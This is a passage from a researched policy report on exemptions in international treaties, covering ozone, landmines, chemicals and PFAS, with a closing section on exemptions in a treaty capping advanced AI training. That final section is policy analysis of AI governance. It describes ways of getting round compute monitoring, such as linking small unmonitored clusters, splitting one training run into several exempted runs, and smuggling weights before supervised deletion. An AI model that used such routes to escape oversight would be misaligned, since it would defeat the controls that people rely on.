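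This is the best statistical support for the claim that exemptions win participation, because it links flexibility to deeper commitments as well as wider membership. But an antidumping tariff responds to a particular group of imports, and trading partners that lose sales have a reason to object. Permission to keep using mercury or a toxic pesticide harms people who may not know about it and are therefore less likely to press a government to stop.

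Research since 2020 has not filled the gap. Kassab and Zaki (2020), in *Agree to Disagree?*, treated flexibility as vague wording. They scored five ozone and climate agreements for precision and followed countries' ratification decisions from 1980 to 2018. Countries were less likely to ratify the vaguer agreements, and the countries that ratified them had higher carbon dioxide emissions.

This seems to contradict the finding that specific targets reduce ratification. But with only five agreements, the effect of vagueness is hard to separate from the effects of other differences between, for example, the Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement. The precision score also includes incentives for developing countries, so part of the apparent benefit of precise wording may come from money. Exemptions can also be very precise, such as those in the Stockholm Convention that list crops and pests.

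*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a 2021 conference paper on world trade agreements, noted that the few studies comparing agreements at their creation had found little evidence that deeper agreements attract fewer members. That weakens the general case for concessions, but it can't show whether one important state would have refused to join without a particular exemption.

### Why a simple comparison can mislead

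Negotiators add exemptions where they expect resistance. Treaties with exemptions may therefore have fewer members than other treaties, even if the exemptions brought members in. Suppose there are 200 treaties, half of them on hard problems and half on easy ones, with these shares of countries ratifying:

| | Hard problems | Easy problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| With exemptions | 80 treaties, 60% ratify | 20 treaties, 90% ratify | 66% |
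| Without exemptions | 20 treaties, 40% ratify | 80 treaties, 80% ratify | 72% |

Exemptions raise ratification by 20 percentage points for hard problems and by 10 for easy ones, yet treaties with exemptions have a lower average ratification rate. A researcher who couldn't tell hard problems from easy ones would wrongly conclude that exemptions discourage ratification. The hot countries' slightly lower ratification rate under the Kigali Amendment could be misread in the same way.

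Controls for a treaty's subject only partly solve this selection problem, because two treaties on pollution can differ greatly in what they cost governments. A second form of selection arises because a study of finished treaties misses any case in which refusing an exemption ended the talks. Bernauer and colleagues recognise that some of the hardest problems may never produce a treaty.

Kucik and Reinhardt avoided some of these difficulties by comparing countries under one set of international rules. Researchers could similarly study the Kigali Amendment by comparing countries just above and just below the temperature threshold for its exemption. There may be too few such countries for a firm answer, but they should be more alike than countries far above and far below the threshold, such as Saudi Arabia and Sweden.

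### The landmine treaty of 1997

Anti-personnel mines explode when someone steps on or near them, and can kill civilians decades after a war. In September 1997, about 90 governments met in Oslo to finish a treaty banning their use, production, stockpiling and transfer. Only governments that had endorsed the goal of a total ban could participate fully. Two thirds of them could adopt the text, so no reluctant state could veto it.

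The United States decided to take part only that August, with several conditions. It wanted to keep using mines in Korea, where they form part of the South's defences against an invasion, and to delay some of the treaty's duties for nine years. It also wanted to keep the small mines it scatters with anti-tank mines to stop enemy soldiers from clearing them. Its other requests included a right to withdraw during a war. By the end, the two points President Clinton called essential were enough time to develop alternatives and protection for the anti-tank systems.

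The conference refused to let the United States keep mines in Korea. The governments leading the talks, including Canada, Norway, Austria and South Africa, had worked with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines for a treaty without exceptions or reservations. They feared that if the United States got an exception, other governments would ask to keep mines on their own dangerous borders. They also hoped to make the weapon unacceptable everywhere, which would be harder if the strongest army still used it. On 17 September Clinton announced that the United States would not sign.

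The treaty does let members keep a small number of mines for training people to find and clear them. Its definition of banned mines excludes anti-vehicle mines with devices that explode when someone tampers with them, which several American allies had. The American system used separate small mines for the same purpose, so the ban covered it. Members also have four years to destroy their stocks and ten years, with possible extensions, to clear mined land.

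Russia, China, India, Pakistan, both Koreas, Israel, Iran and Egypt stayed out along with the United States. The nine-year delay probably wouldn't have secured American membership. Clinton set 2006 as the target for replacing the mines in Korea, but in 2004 the Bush administration gave up the goal of joining. If the conference had agreed to the delay, the United States might well have asked for more time when it ended. The Senate would also have had to approve the treaty.

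American policy moved towards the treaty anyway. The United States had stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, so the treaty didn't cause that change. In 2014 the Obama administration promised not to use them outside Korea, which came close to accepting the ban with the exemption the United States had requested in 1997. But a national policy is easy to change. President Trump lifted the restriction in 2020, President Biden restored it in 2022, and in November 2024 Biden approved sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, a party to the treaty.

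States outside the treaty that faced a war or a tense border changed their behavior less. India and Pakistan laid mines along their border in 2001–02, and Russia has used them extensively in Ukraine since 2022. By the break-even test for participation, a ban is weakest when it leaves out the heaviest users. The conference answered that exempting those users would have allowed mines exactly where they wanted to lay them.

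### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026, reducing its membership from 166 to 161. All five border Russia and said that its war against Ukraine had changed their security. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed, so the threat alone doesn't explain the departures.

One interpretation, based on Rosendorff and Milner's model, is that these governments left the treaty altogether because it gave them no way to suspend a single obligation. Leaving also freed them from its bans on producing and transferring mines. A temporary exemption for a threatened border might have kept them as members.

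Letting threatened states keep mines for their borders could also have made their membership worth much less. Finland, which stayed out of the treaty until 2012, destroyed about a million mines after joining. With such an exemption, it could have joined earlier and kept most of them. A government that leaves now has to buy or manufacture new mines, which takes time and money. The strict rule therefore reduced stocks for years even in countries that later left.

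The treaty also limits when a state can leave. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, but if the state is at war by then, it must wait until the war ends. This would have prevented Ukraine from leaving during the Russian invasion. In July 2025 Ukraine instead declared that it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not provide for. The limit works only if governments under attack accept it, and Ukraine evidently thought it could not.

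### Trade limits, money and time

The Montreal Protocol gave governments a reason to join that the landmine treaty lacked. It bars members from trading controlled gases with non-members. According to Gilligan, its first members, 29 states and the European Community, accounted for 82% of world CFC consumption when the treaty took effect in 1989. A country that stayed out risked losing access to most of the market.

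Trade limits are a serious rival explanation for the treaty's wide membership. They penalize countries for staying out, rather than making it easier to join as an exemption does, and they don't let any member continue a banned use. Fear of such limits also helped win American chemical companies' support for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

*Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, a conference paper based on 647 agreements, supports this explanation. It argues that when a treaty restricts the trade of businesses in non-member countries, those businesses press their governments to join. Agreements with provisions that restrict economic activity had more amendments, and the paper links trade provisions to new members. Selection could affect this result too, because governments may be more willing to restrict trade in treaties they already expect to develop over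 time.

Another conference paper, *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties*, distinguishes benefits that members can deny to outsiders, such as access to a market, from those that everyone receives, such as a more stable climate. It compared emissions in participating states with those in a weighted group of non-participants, and found no measurable effect from the Kyoto Protocol or the Paris Agreement but a sharp fall in HFC emissions among members of the Kigali Amendment.

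The paper attributes the difference to Kigali's place within the Montreal Protocol. But trade limits can't be the direct cause, because the amendment's ban on HFC trade with outsiders doesn't start until 2033. Companies may have acted early because they expected the ban. Some early members were also cutting HFCs under their own laws, and HFCs were easier to replace than fossil fuels.

Funding and longer timetables are also alternatives to exemptions. In Bernauer and colleagues' study, the result for assistance is far larger than any other, even if money explains only part of it. The evidence on timetables comes mostly from single cases, such as India's acceptance of the Kigali Amendment. Gilligan's model gives a reason to expect longer timetables to help, since a later date temporarily sets a weaker limit for a particular state.

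Treaties usually offer these inducements together, which makes it hard to attribute ratification to any one of them. Suppose joining a treaty would cost a country $10 million, and the country values funding at $4 million, avoiding trade limits at $5 million and an exemption at $3 million. The package is worth $12 million, so the country joins. Without any one of the three, the other two would be worth less than $10 million and the country would stay out. Each of the three is therefore decisive, yet $2 million more in funding would have brought the country in without an exemption.

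## Expiry dates, expert review and burden of proof compared

Treaty parties mainly use three safeguards to keep an exemption from outlasting the need for it: an expiry date, expert review of each request, and a burden of proof on the applicant. The evidence supports using the three together but is too thin to rank them, partly because most exemptions combine them. It also suggests that much depends on whether a use continues or stops when the evidence about that use is unclear or the decision is late.

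| | Expiry date | Expert review | Burden of proof on the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody acts | The use stops | Depends on the rule around the review | The use stops |
| Who produces evidence | Nobody, until a user wants more time | Mostly the applicant | The applicant |
| Who decides | The parties, if someone seeks an extension | Usually the parties, on the experts' advice | A regulator or the parties |
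| Main cost | Losses for users who can't switch in time | Experts' time, often every year | Studies for applicants, files for officials |
| Typical failure | Routine renewal | Reliance on applicants' data, political override | Backlogs, an advantage for large firms |

### Who loses when the evidence is unclear

Suppose a regulator receives 100 requests for exemptions. Thirty are for unnecessary uses, because a workable alternative exists, and the other 70 are for necessary ones. The evidence is clear for 60% of each kind, so the regulator correctly refuses 18 requests and approves 42. That leaves 40 unclear requests, 12 for unnecessary uses and 28 for necessary ones.

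| Rule for unclear requests | Approved | Refused | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve them | 82 | 18 | 12 unnecessary uses continue |
| Refuse them | 42 | 58 | 28 necessary uses stop |

Approving unclear requests produces fewer mistakes, but the two kinds of mistake may not be equally serious. Refusing them is better if continuing an unnecessary use does more than 28/12, or about 2.3, times as much harm as stopping a necessary one. That could be true of a chemical that stays in the environment for centuries, but probably not if many of the necessary uses are medical.

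The rule also affects the evidence that applicants submit. If the regulator refuses unclear requests, applicants with a real need have a strong reason to prove it. If their better evidence settles 90% of the necessary uses, only seven of those uses would stop instead of 28. If the regulator approves unclear requests, an applicant with a workable alternative gains by staying vague. If the evidence settles only 30% of the unnecessary uses, 21 of them would continue instead of 12. This is a good argument for placing the burden on applicants, who usually know their own processes best. The argument is weaker when applicants don't know the facts, as with the aircraft makers whose suppliers used UV-328.

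A regulator could also approve unclear requests for one year and demand the missing evidence. If the evidence settled 60% of the remaining cases each year, the 12 unnecessary uses would fall to about five in the second year and two in the third, without stopping any necessary use. But the regulator would have to repeat the review each year, and some applicants would keep stalling.

The same choice arises when a decision is late. Under REACH, companies that applied on time can continue until the Commission decides. Minnesota plans the opposite for PFAS, the long-lasting chemicals that the EU also wants to restrict. From January 2032, the state will ban almost all products with intentionally added PFAS unless its pollution agency has found the use "currently unavoidable". A manufacturer still waiting for a decision then would have to stop selling, according to Mondaq's *Comments On Minnesota's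 Draft Concepts For A CUU Rule* (2026). If the agency had decided only 80 of the 100 requests by then, the other 20 uses would stop, including about 14 necessary ones. The agency has suggested a 2030 application deadline for existing products to give itself time.

### How each safeguard fails

Exemptions can outlast their expiry dates through routine renewal, and sometimes while a renewal decision is still pending. The EU's RoHS Directive, which restricts lead and other hazardous substances in electrical equipment, sets end dates for exemptions. If a user applies for renewal on time, the exemption continues until the Commission decides. If the Commission refuses, users still have another 12 to 18 months, as the industry association ZVEI explains in *Factsheet exemption processes in RoHS and ELV* (2024).

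Exemptions for lead in glass and ceramic components were due to expire between 2021 and 2024, but the EU did not pass new ones until 2025, according to Product Compliance Institute's *EU new RoHS exemptions passed* (2025). The technical assessment had found substitutes impracticable or unreliable, so the renewal may well have been justified. But a weak application gets the same extra time. If a company applies 18 months before its exemption ends and the Commission takes four years to refuse, the company gains three and a half to four years.

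The RoHS dates still removed some exemptions. NovaLoop, a consultancy, counted 90 that were due to expire on the same day and found that nobody had applied to renew 35 of them. Some of those 35 may have had no users left, but the dates ended them without a dispute. According to the European Commission's *Exemptions Procedure*, the rules are stricter for newcomers, who must comply until the Commission approves a new exemption. Existing users therefore have an advantage over newcomers with an equally good case.

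Expert review has a different weakness in that applicants supply most of the facts. The experts reviewing methyl bromide exemptions at first took governments' word for thousands of tonnes they couldn't assess. Governments can also override good advice, as when they added chlorpyrifos exemptions that the review committee had not proposed. An override may be legitimate, since experts have no special authority to decide how much risk a society should accept, but it can also reflect which industries have the most influence.

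Placing the burden of proof on applicants creates work for them and for officials, and REACH decisions have come long after their legal deadline. Applying also costs small firms more relative to their sales. A €200,000 application would cost 20% of annual sales for a workshop that sells €1 million of goods a year, but 0.02% for a company that sells €1 billion. Small firms can share an application, as the chromium platers did, though the evidence may then be too general to test. Maine, which has its own ban on PFAS in products, plans to group requests into at least one round of rulemaking a year, according to Pierce Atwood's *Maine PFAS Tracker* (2026). This saves officials time but can leave a late applicant waiting for the next round.

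### The essential-use test and PFAS

The "essential use" concept tries to combine the safeguards. It comes from the Montreal Protocol's test for CFCs, which asked whether society needed a use and whether a feasible alternative existed. Cousins, Goldenman and colleagues (2019), in *The concept of essential use*, proposed extending it to PFAS and divided the uses into three groups:

- **Non-essential:** uses such as dental floss and ski wax, which regulators can ban even if no alternative exists.
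- **Substitutable:** uses with an important function that an alternative can now perform, such as most firefighting foams.
- **Essential:** uses such as certain medical devices, which can continue while researchers look for alternatives.

The test saves work because regulators don't have to find a substitute for something that people can do without. But of the 17 uses that Cousins and colleagues summarised, six could fall either inside or outside the essential group. Some of these, such as medical devices, cover many products that would be easier to classify separately. Others were disputed. American forces could not switch to fluorine-free firefighting foam at the time because a military standard required fluorinated chemistry, so the apparent need came partly from a rule that the government could change.

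The European Commission's *Guiding criteria and principles for the essential use concept in EU legislation* (2024) set out a similar test for the most harmful substances. Officials can first check either the need for the use or the lack of alternatives, whichever is easier, and stop if the use fails that check. They must also consider context, since a substance might be essential in a surgical lamp but not in a household one. The Commission recommends time limits for most uses that pass, and conditions that can include substitution plans and limits on quantity.

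The criteria have no legal force until a law adopts them, and each law would have to specify who assesses a use and who decides. The Commission has dropped the full revision of REACH, which would have been an obvious place for the criteria.

One objection is that deciding what is "essential" is a political judgement. *Regulating “forever chemicals”* argues that chemists and toxicologists can assess alternatives, but what society needs to function depends on people's beliefs and preferences. The Commission's list of critical purposes includes defence, data processing and cultural heritage as well as energy and water, so many industries could claim to serve one of them. However, governments make the same kind of judgement whenever they bargain over a list of exemptions, and a written test requires them to give reasons. They could also divide the work, with politicians choosing which purposes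 count as essential and experts judging the alternatives.

Critics also call the test blunt. One critic quoted in Food Packaging Forum's *Essential use concept to aid PFAS phase out* pointed out that medical devices and dental floss both use fluoropolymers, a type of PFAS that the critic described as inert and of no significant toxicity concern in any product. ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment accepts that evidence of harm from fluoropolymers themselves is limited. But it notes that making and disposing of them releases other PFAS, according to Mondaq's *RAC And Draft SEAC Opinions Support REACH PFAS Restriction With Targeted Derogations* (2026). A product that is safe to use can therefore still cause pollution, which is easier to justify for a medical device than for dental floss.

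The EU's planned PFAS restriction lends some support to the complaint that such assessments are slow. ECHA's committees finished in November 2026, after almost five and a half years of formal evaluation, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* (2026). A day earlier, the European Court of Auditors accused the EU of not doing enough to contain PFAS, according to Green Savers' *Agência europeia favorável a restrições na UE para químicos eternos* (2026). Most of the proposed exemptions would last 13.5 years from a regulation expected in 2029 or 2030, according to National Law Review's *Second Public Consultation on PFAS EU Restriction Just Started* (2026). But the committees weighed the costs and benefits of restricting each use, which requires much more data than an essential-use test that can reject a use for being merely decorative.

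Maine has quickly applied a version of the test. Companies had until June 2025 to request exemptions from a ban starting in January 2026. The state received 11 requests, five of them for cookware, according to National Law Review. It had approved two by October, according to Fox Rothschild's *Maine DEP issues initial currently unavoidable use determinations for PFAS containing products* (2025). Both covered parts of containers for cleaning products. Other regulators might approve a much larger share, because refusing non-stick pans in one small state is easier than refusing semiconductors across the EU.

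Minnesota has banned PFAS outright in several consumer products. In 2023, before its ban on PFAS in food packaging, 58% of the packages it tested had no elevated PFAS levels. In 2026, 92% of tested packages complied with the law, according to National Law Review's *Minnesota Finds Decrease in Certain Consumer Products Containing PFAS* (2026). Although the 2026 sample contained only 38 packages and other states were also restricting PFAS, the change suggests that regulators can ban some uses without inviting applications first.

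### How the cases compare

The last column of the table rates how well each case shows that the safeguards themselves produced the outcome.

| Case | Safeguards | Outcome | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC inhalers | Yearly expiry, expert review, strict test of need, later a cut-off date | Exemptions ended after twenty years | Moderate: a sharp fall followed the cut-off, but new inhalers were also arriving |
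| Methyl bromide | Yearly expiry, expert review, looser test of need | Exemptions fell from 16,050 tonnes to zero | Moderate: governments asked for less each year, partly because alternatives spread |
| Hot-climate air conditioning | Four-year terms, separate reporting, no Multilateral Fund money | All eight claimants withdrew | Weak: most didn't need the exemption |
| Stockholm exemptions | Expiry, usually after five years | One country requested an extension | Weak: many reports are missing and some governments stayed outside |
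| DDT | Reporting, no end date | Use fell 94% from its 2008 peak | Weak: insects had become resistant |
| Mercury in gold mining | National plans, no end date | Use roughly unchanged | Weak: estimates are rough and miners are hard to reach |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Purpose test, inspections, one-tonne cap on Schedule 1 chemicals | Few known diversions by industry | Weak: most companies have no use for weapons |
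| REACH | Burden on applicants, expert review, review periods | No applications for 27 of 59 substances, but long delays for chromium | Moderate: applying is costly, but nobody has followed the former users |
| RoHS | Expiry dates, expert review | No renewal requests for 35 of 90 exemptions | Weak: some may have had no users |
| PFAS in Maine | Burden on applicants, use stops by default | Two of 11 requests approved | Strong for the refusals, none yet for what manufacturers did next |

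The cases with moderate evidence all combine expert review, a time limit and some requirement that applicants show a need. This supports using the safeguards together but doesn't show which matters most. The DDT case shows that a decline alone doesn't prove that any safeguard worked.

### Combinations worth using

For most exemptions, the best-supported design is a fixed end date, under which any user who wants longer bears the burden of proof and experts check the claim. If the decision is late, users who applied on time should get a short extension with a fixed limit. Unlimited extensions reward weak applications, as REACH and RoHS show. Minnesota's plan gives no extension while a decision is pending, so a slow agency could stop a necessary use, and lawmakers might then postpone the whole ban.

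Parties should also test whether an exemption is needed before they first grant it. The Stockholm Convention has no clear criteria for first exemptions, but Cousins and colleagues note that the parties adopted an essential-use test for extending production exemptions. By the time that test applies, the user may have spent five more years investing in the old substance.

A declining cap on quantity limits the damage from a wrong approval. If exempted users start with 100 tonnes a year and experts wrongly approve every request, a cap that falls by 20% annually limits use over five years to about 336 tonnes instead of 500. A cap also gives users a reason to oppose new exemptions, since they all share the same quantity, as under the HCFC servicing allowance. But methyl bromide exemptions fell quickly without a fixed schedule, so a cap may add little where alternatives are spreading fast. A cap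 also requires a quantity that officials can measure, and it can cut off users before they have an alternative.

Governments can't enforce a cap without separate figures for exempted use and for stocks, and the parties lacked these figures for American methyl bromide. Maine requires companies with an approved use to notify the state and pay a fee, according to Maine DEP's *PFAS in Products* (2026). Mondaq's *ECHA Committees Advance Broad PFAS Restriction Under REACH* (2026) reports that ECHA's risk committee also wants site management plans and emissions monitoring for exempted PFAS uses. Such reporting can be hard to start. Minnesota has repeatedly postponed its first PFAS reports, most recently to give manufacturers more time to get information from suppliers, according to National Law Review's *Minnesota Extends PFAS in Products Reporting Deadline to September 15, 2026* (2026).

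The evidence can't yet show whether yearly review works better than a five-year expiry date, or how much a cap adds to either. Nobody has yet tested withholding money from exempted users on a country with a pressing need. PFAS may offer a better comparison in the 2030s, if Minnesota stops uses it hasn't ruled on while the EU lets the same uses continue in the eight sectors its experts haven't assessed in detail. Researchers would have to check whether manufacturers had found alternatives or stopped selling in Minnesota.

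## Exemptions in a treaty restricting advanced AI

Negotiators of a treaty that capped or halted the training of the most capable AI systems would hear many of the same exemption requests as those who negotiated limits on methyl bromide and mercury. Granting the wrong one could do far more damage, because extra methyl bromide harms the ozone layer roughly in proportion to its quantity, while a single exempted training run could produce the system the treaty exists to prevent.

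Most of the likely requests for exemptions concern small models, existing models or tools for one job. These don't require large-scale training, so a treaty that restricts only such training can leave them alone. Exemptions for defence and for safety research are harder to handle, because armed forces resist inspection and some safety researchers will want to train the kind of system that the treaty bans.

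### What the draft treaties permit

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves.

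| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Approved methods only, with written consent from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) | Only in a declared and monitored facility |
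| Running existing models | Permitted, with monitoring of large clusters |

The 10²⁴ limit is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, used about three times as much training compute, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains this caution by describing catastrophe as the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods.

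Small-scale training is a scope exclusion rather than an exemption, because it needs no permission. The draft also has an exemption clause, under which a technical body may authorise "carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director considers safe. These may include supervised training above 10²⁴ FLOP. The United States and China, the only initial members of the governing council, can each veto a carveout.

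The clause sets no end date, compute limit or standard of proof for carve-outs. The agreement lasts indefinitely, with a review conference every three years. Annexes could add stricter terms, but as written the two vetoes are almost the only safeguard.

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrows principles from the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its preamble would allow human-level AI or superintelligence only once the international community was confident it could control them. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to end the ban.

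### Where governments and companies stand

The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times. A treaty without the United States would cover at most a quarter of capacity. A treaty without China could cover 85%, but China's 15% might be enough for a dangerous training run.

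The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Its aims include sharing ways to test advanced models and warning each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The announced agenda does not include a cap on training.

In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that people must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement recorded the agreement, and quotes Trump opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but a government can support that aim without accepting a limit on AI training.

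Britain wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The compact's proposed principles don't include a cap. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* lists them as human control, transparency from developers, independent assessment and public benefit.

Some companies have gone further in public. Anthropic said in June that the world should have the option of a temporary pause, if major developers in several countries stopped together under rules everyone could verify (Channels TV's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development*, 2026). It has since delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. On 30 November, OpenAI called for limits on how capable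 superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. It also said there that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, so it would presumably want a limit above its current models.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still wrote that there was no political will for their draft when they published it in conference proceedings in July. Any account of who would demand which exemption is therefore a prediction.

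### Six likely requests

| Request | Likely supporters | Could refusal keep a major state out? | Can inspectors separate it? | Could it produce the prohibited system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-scale training | Universities, start-ups, hobbyists | Probably not | Yes, unless many sites work together | Unlikely now, more likely as methods improve |
| Existing models | AI companies and their customers | Very likely | Mostly | Not directly, but they could help design it |
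| Medical and scientific systems | Hospitals, drug companies, health ministries | Possibly | Yes for narrow tools, poorly for general models | Unlikely if the tool is narrow |
| Defence | Armed forces and intelligence agencies | Very likely | Poorly, because of secrecy | Yes |
| Large data centres | Their owners and investors, the US government | Very likely for the United States | Yes, with constant monitoring | Yes, if the chips switch to training |
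| Safety research | AI companies, universities, government institutes | Probably not | Poorly | Yes, if it includes large training runs |

Excluding small-scale training is safe only while the sites stay small and separate. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A hundred groups of 16 chips, each legal on its own, could reach 10²⁴ in about a week if they were linked without losing speed. The chips would cost roughly $50 million. The draft therefore forbids owners from linking unmonitored groups and restricts research on training across scattered sites.

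Banning existing models would disrupt businesses and public services in every large economy, and governments couldn't recall the models that people have already downloaded. Inspectors can mostly distinguish running a model from training one, because with 2025 methods training needs much faster connections between chips than running does. A data centre with slower cables could serve customers but not train a large model.

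The case for leaving existing models alone has weakened since Scher and colleagues wrote the draft. They judged that the models of August 2025 could not obviously do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting that AI had dramatically accelerated its own development work. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in November that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If a permitted model can do AI research, inspectors also have to check what people use it for, which is much harder than checking whether a chip is training. A cut-off date for exempt models would help, but only if the parties set it before models can do AI research.

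Medical and scientific tools are easier to exempt. A model trained only on X-rays can do little besides read X-rays, and the draft treaty leaves research on specific applications unrestricted if it doesn't advance general abilities. A harder case would be a company that wants to train a large general-purpose model and sell it to hospitals. Inspectors could often tell the two kinds of model apart because the draft gives them access to the code and data before a monitored training run begins. Almost any general model has some medical use, so an exemption should depend on what goes into the model.

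Armed forces will probably demand a full exemption, like the one for national defence in the Council of Europe's AI convention. In a treaty that caps training, this would let a government move a banned project onto a military base. A better compromise, closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention, would let armed forces run AI in their own data centres but not train it above the cap. The draft offers sensitive sites more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. But secure monitoring built into the chips may take another two to five years to develop, and chips that nobody can verify must stay switched off. A government that would neither admit foreign inspectors nor leave its chips off would have to stay out of the treaty.

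Owners of large data centres stand to lose the most money. The draft lets them keep their buildings and chips and continue running old models under supervision. This makes American consent more plausible, but it leaves in place the equipment needed for a violation. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under twelve days. Monitoring at these sites must therefore be continuous, since a training run could finish before even a monthly inspection. If governments instead dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them, Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

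### Where the comparison with chemicals fails

If the parties to the Montreal Protocol approved too much methyl bromide one year, they could limit the harm by approving less the next. Parties to an AI treaty can't rely on being able to correct a mistaken exemption. The average risk of an exempted run is also a poor guide, since nearly all such runs might be harmless and the remaining one catastrophic.

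A fixed compute limit also becomes looser over time, because improved methods achieve the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty starts would need about 10²³ FLOP two years later.

| Years after the start | FLOP needed | Time on 16 H100s |
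|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days |

By the fifth year, the owner of 16 unmonitored chips could legally train such a model over a long weekend without telling anyone. This is the main argument for restricting research on training methods as well as training itself. If restricting research slowed progress to a factor of 1.5 a year, the compute needed to reach this capability would stay above the 10²² reporting threshold for about eleven years instead of four.

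The draft lets the technical body's director lower the limits immediately, but the higher limits return after thirty days unless both the United States and China approve the change. The parties could reverse this default by cutting the limits by two thirds every year unless both governments voted to keep them. These cuts would sometimes block harmless training, particularly if progress had slowed, but whoever wanted the higher limits would have to make the case for them.

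Another option is to limit capability directly. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI suggests basing thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Such a threshold would account for improvements in training methods, which a compute limit misses. But inspectors can measure a model's perplexity only once training is under way, and Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can confidently predict what a new system will be able to do. Perplexity is therefore better suited to stopping a run early than to deciding whether it may start.

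Expiry dates on exemptions are also less effective for AI than for chemicals. A farmer uses up methyl bromide and an exempted air conditioner eventually wears out, but model weights last indefinitely and anyone who holds them can copy them. A trillion weights at one byte each fit on an ordinary hard drive. Ending an exemption can prevent further training runs, but it does not remove the models already trained under it.

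These differences matter less for other kinds of AI harm. Fraud and routine cyberattacks increase with the number of people using AI, much as ozone damage increases with the tonnage of chemicals released. British authorities received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. For such harms, exempting a small group of users does limited damage, and a fairly generous exemption may be justified if it wins wide participation.

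Refusing exemptions can also fail to prevent the catastrophic run if it keeps a leading state out of the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without wider enforcement might gain a couple of years before somebody else did. A strict treaty that lacks important states could therefore delay the prohibited system only briefly.

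### A specimen clause for safety research

The case for a real exemption is strongest for safety research, because the conditions Scher and colleagues suggest for ending the halt include years of success in solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). Researchers confined to weak models might never learn whether their methods work on strong ones. But much of this work needs no exemption, because it can use the dozens of models above the limit that already exist. Researchers need a new training run mainly to study training itself, for example to test whether a different method produces a model that is easier to control.

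The following clause is an illustration that would fit within the MIRI draft.

| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Applicant | A government, on behalf of one named laboratory and one experiment |
| Evidence | Proof that neither existing models nor a run below the general limit could answer the question, with all code and data |
| Compute cap | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP per model, and 10²⁵ FLOP a year for all exempted runs worldwide; both fall whenever the general limit falls |
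| Methods | The approved list, plus the one new method under test |
| Inspection | American and Chinese inspectors on site throughout, with tests after each tenth of the run; either can stop it |
| Expiry | Twelve months, after which the laboratory deletes the weights under supervision |
| Default | No decision within 90 days means refusal; if inspectors are absent or disagree, the run stops |

The cap for one model matches the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, so an exempted run using 2025 methods should produce a model not much more capable than one people can already download. The yearly limit allows three such runs, so laboratories would have to compete for them and have a reason to criticise one another's weaker applications.

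The permission to test a new method is the most dangerous term. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, and might accidentally improve its general capability. A laboratory could therefore pass off ordinary commercial research as safety research. Even if it deleted the weights, its staff would remember what worked. The clause could require the laboratory to give its results to the technical body and ban it from using the method elsewhere, but inspectors would struggle to enforce that ban.

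A developer could also try to split one large run into several permitted ones. If it trained a model to the cap and then obtained two more exemptions to continue from the same weights, the final model would have received 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The cap therefore has to apply to the model and all its descendants. Copies are harder to control, because a single employee could smuggle the weights out before the supervised deletion.

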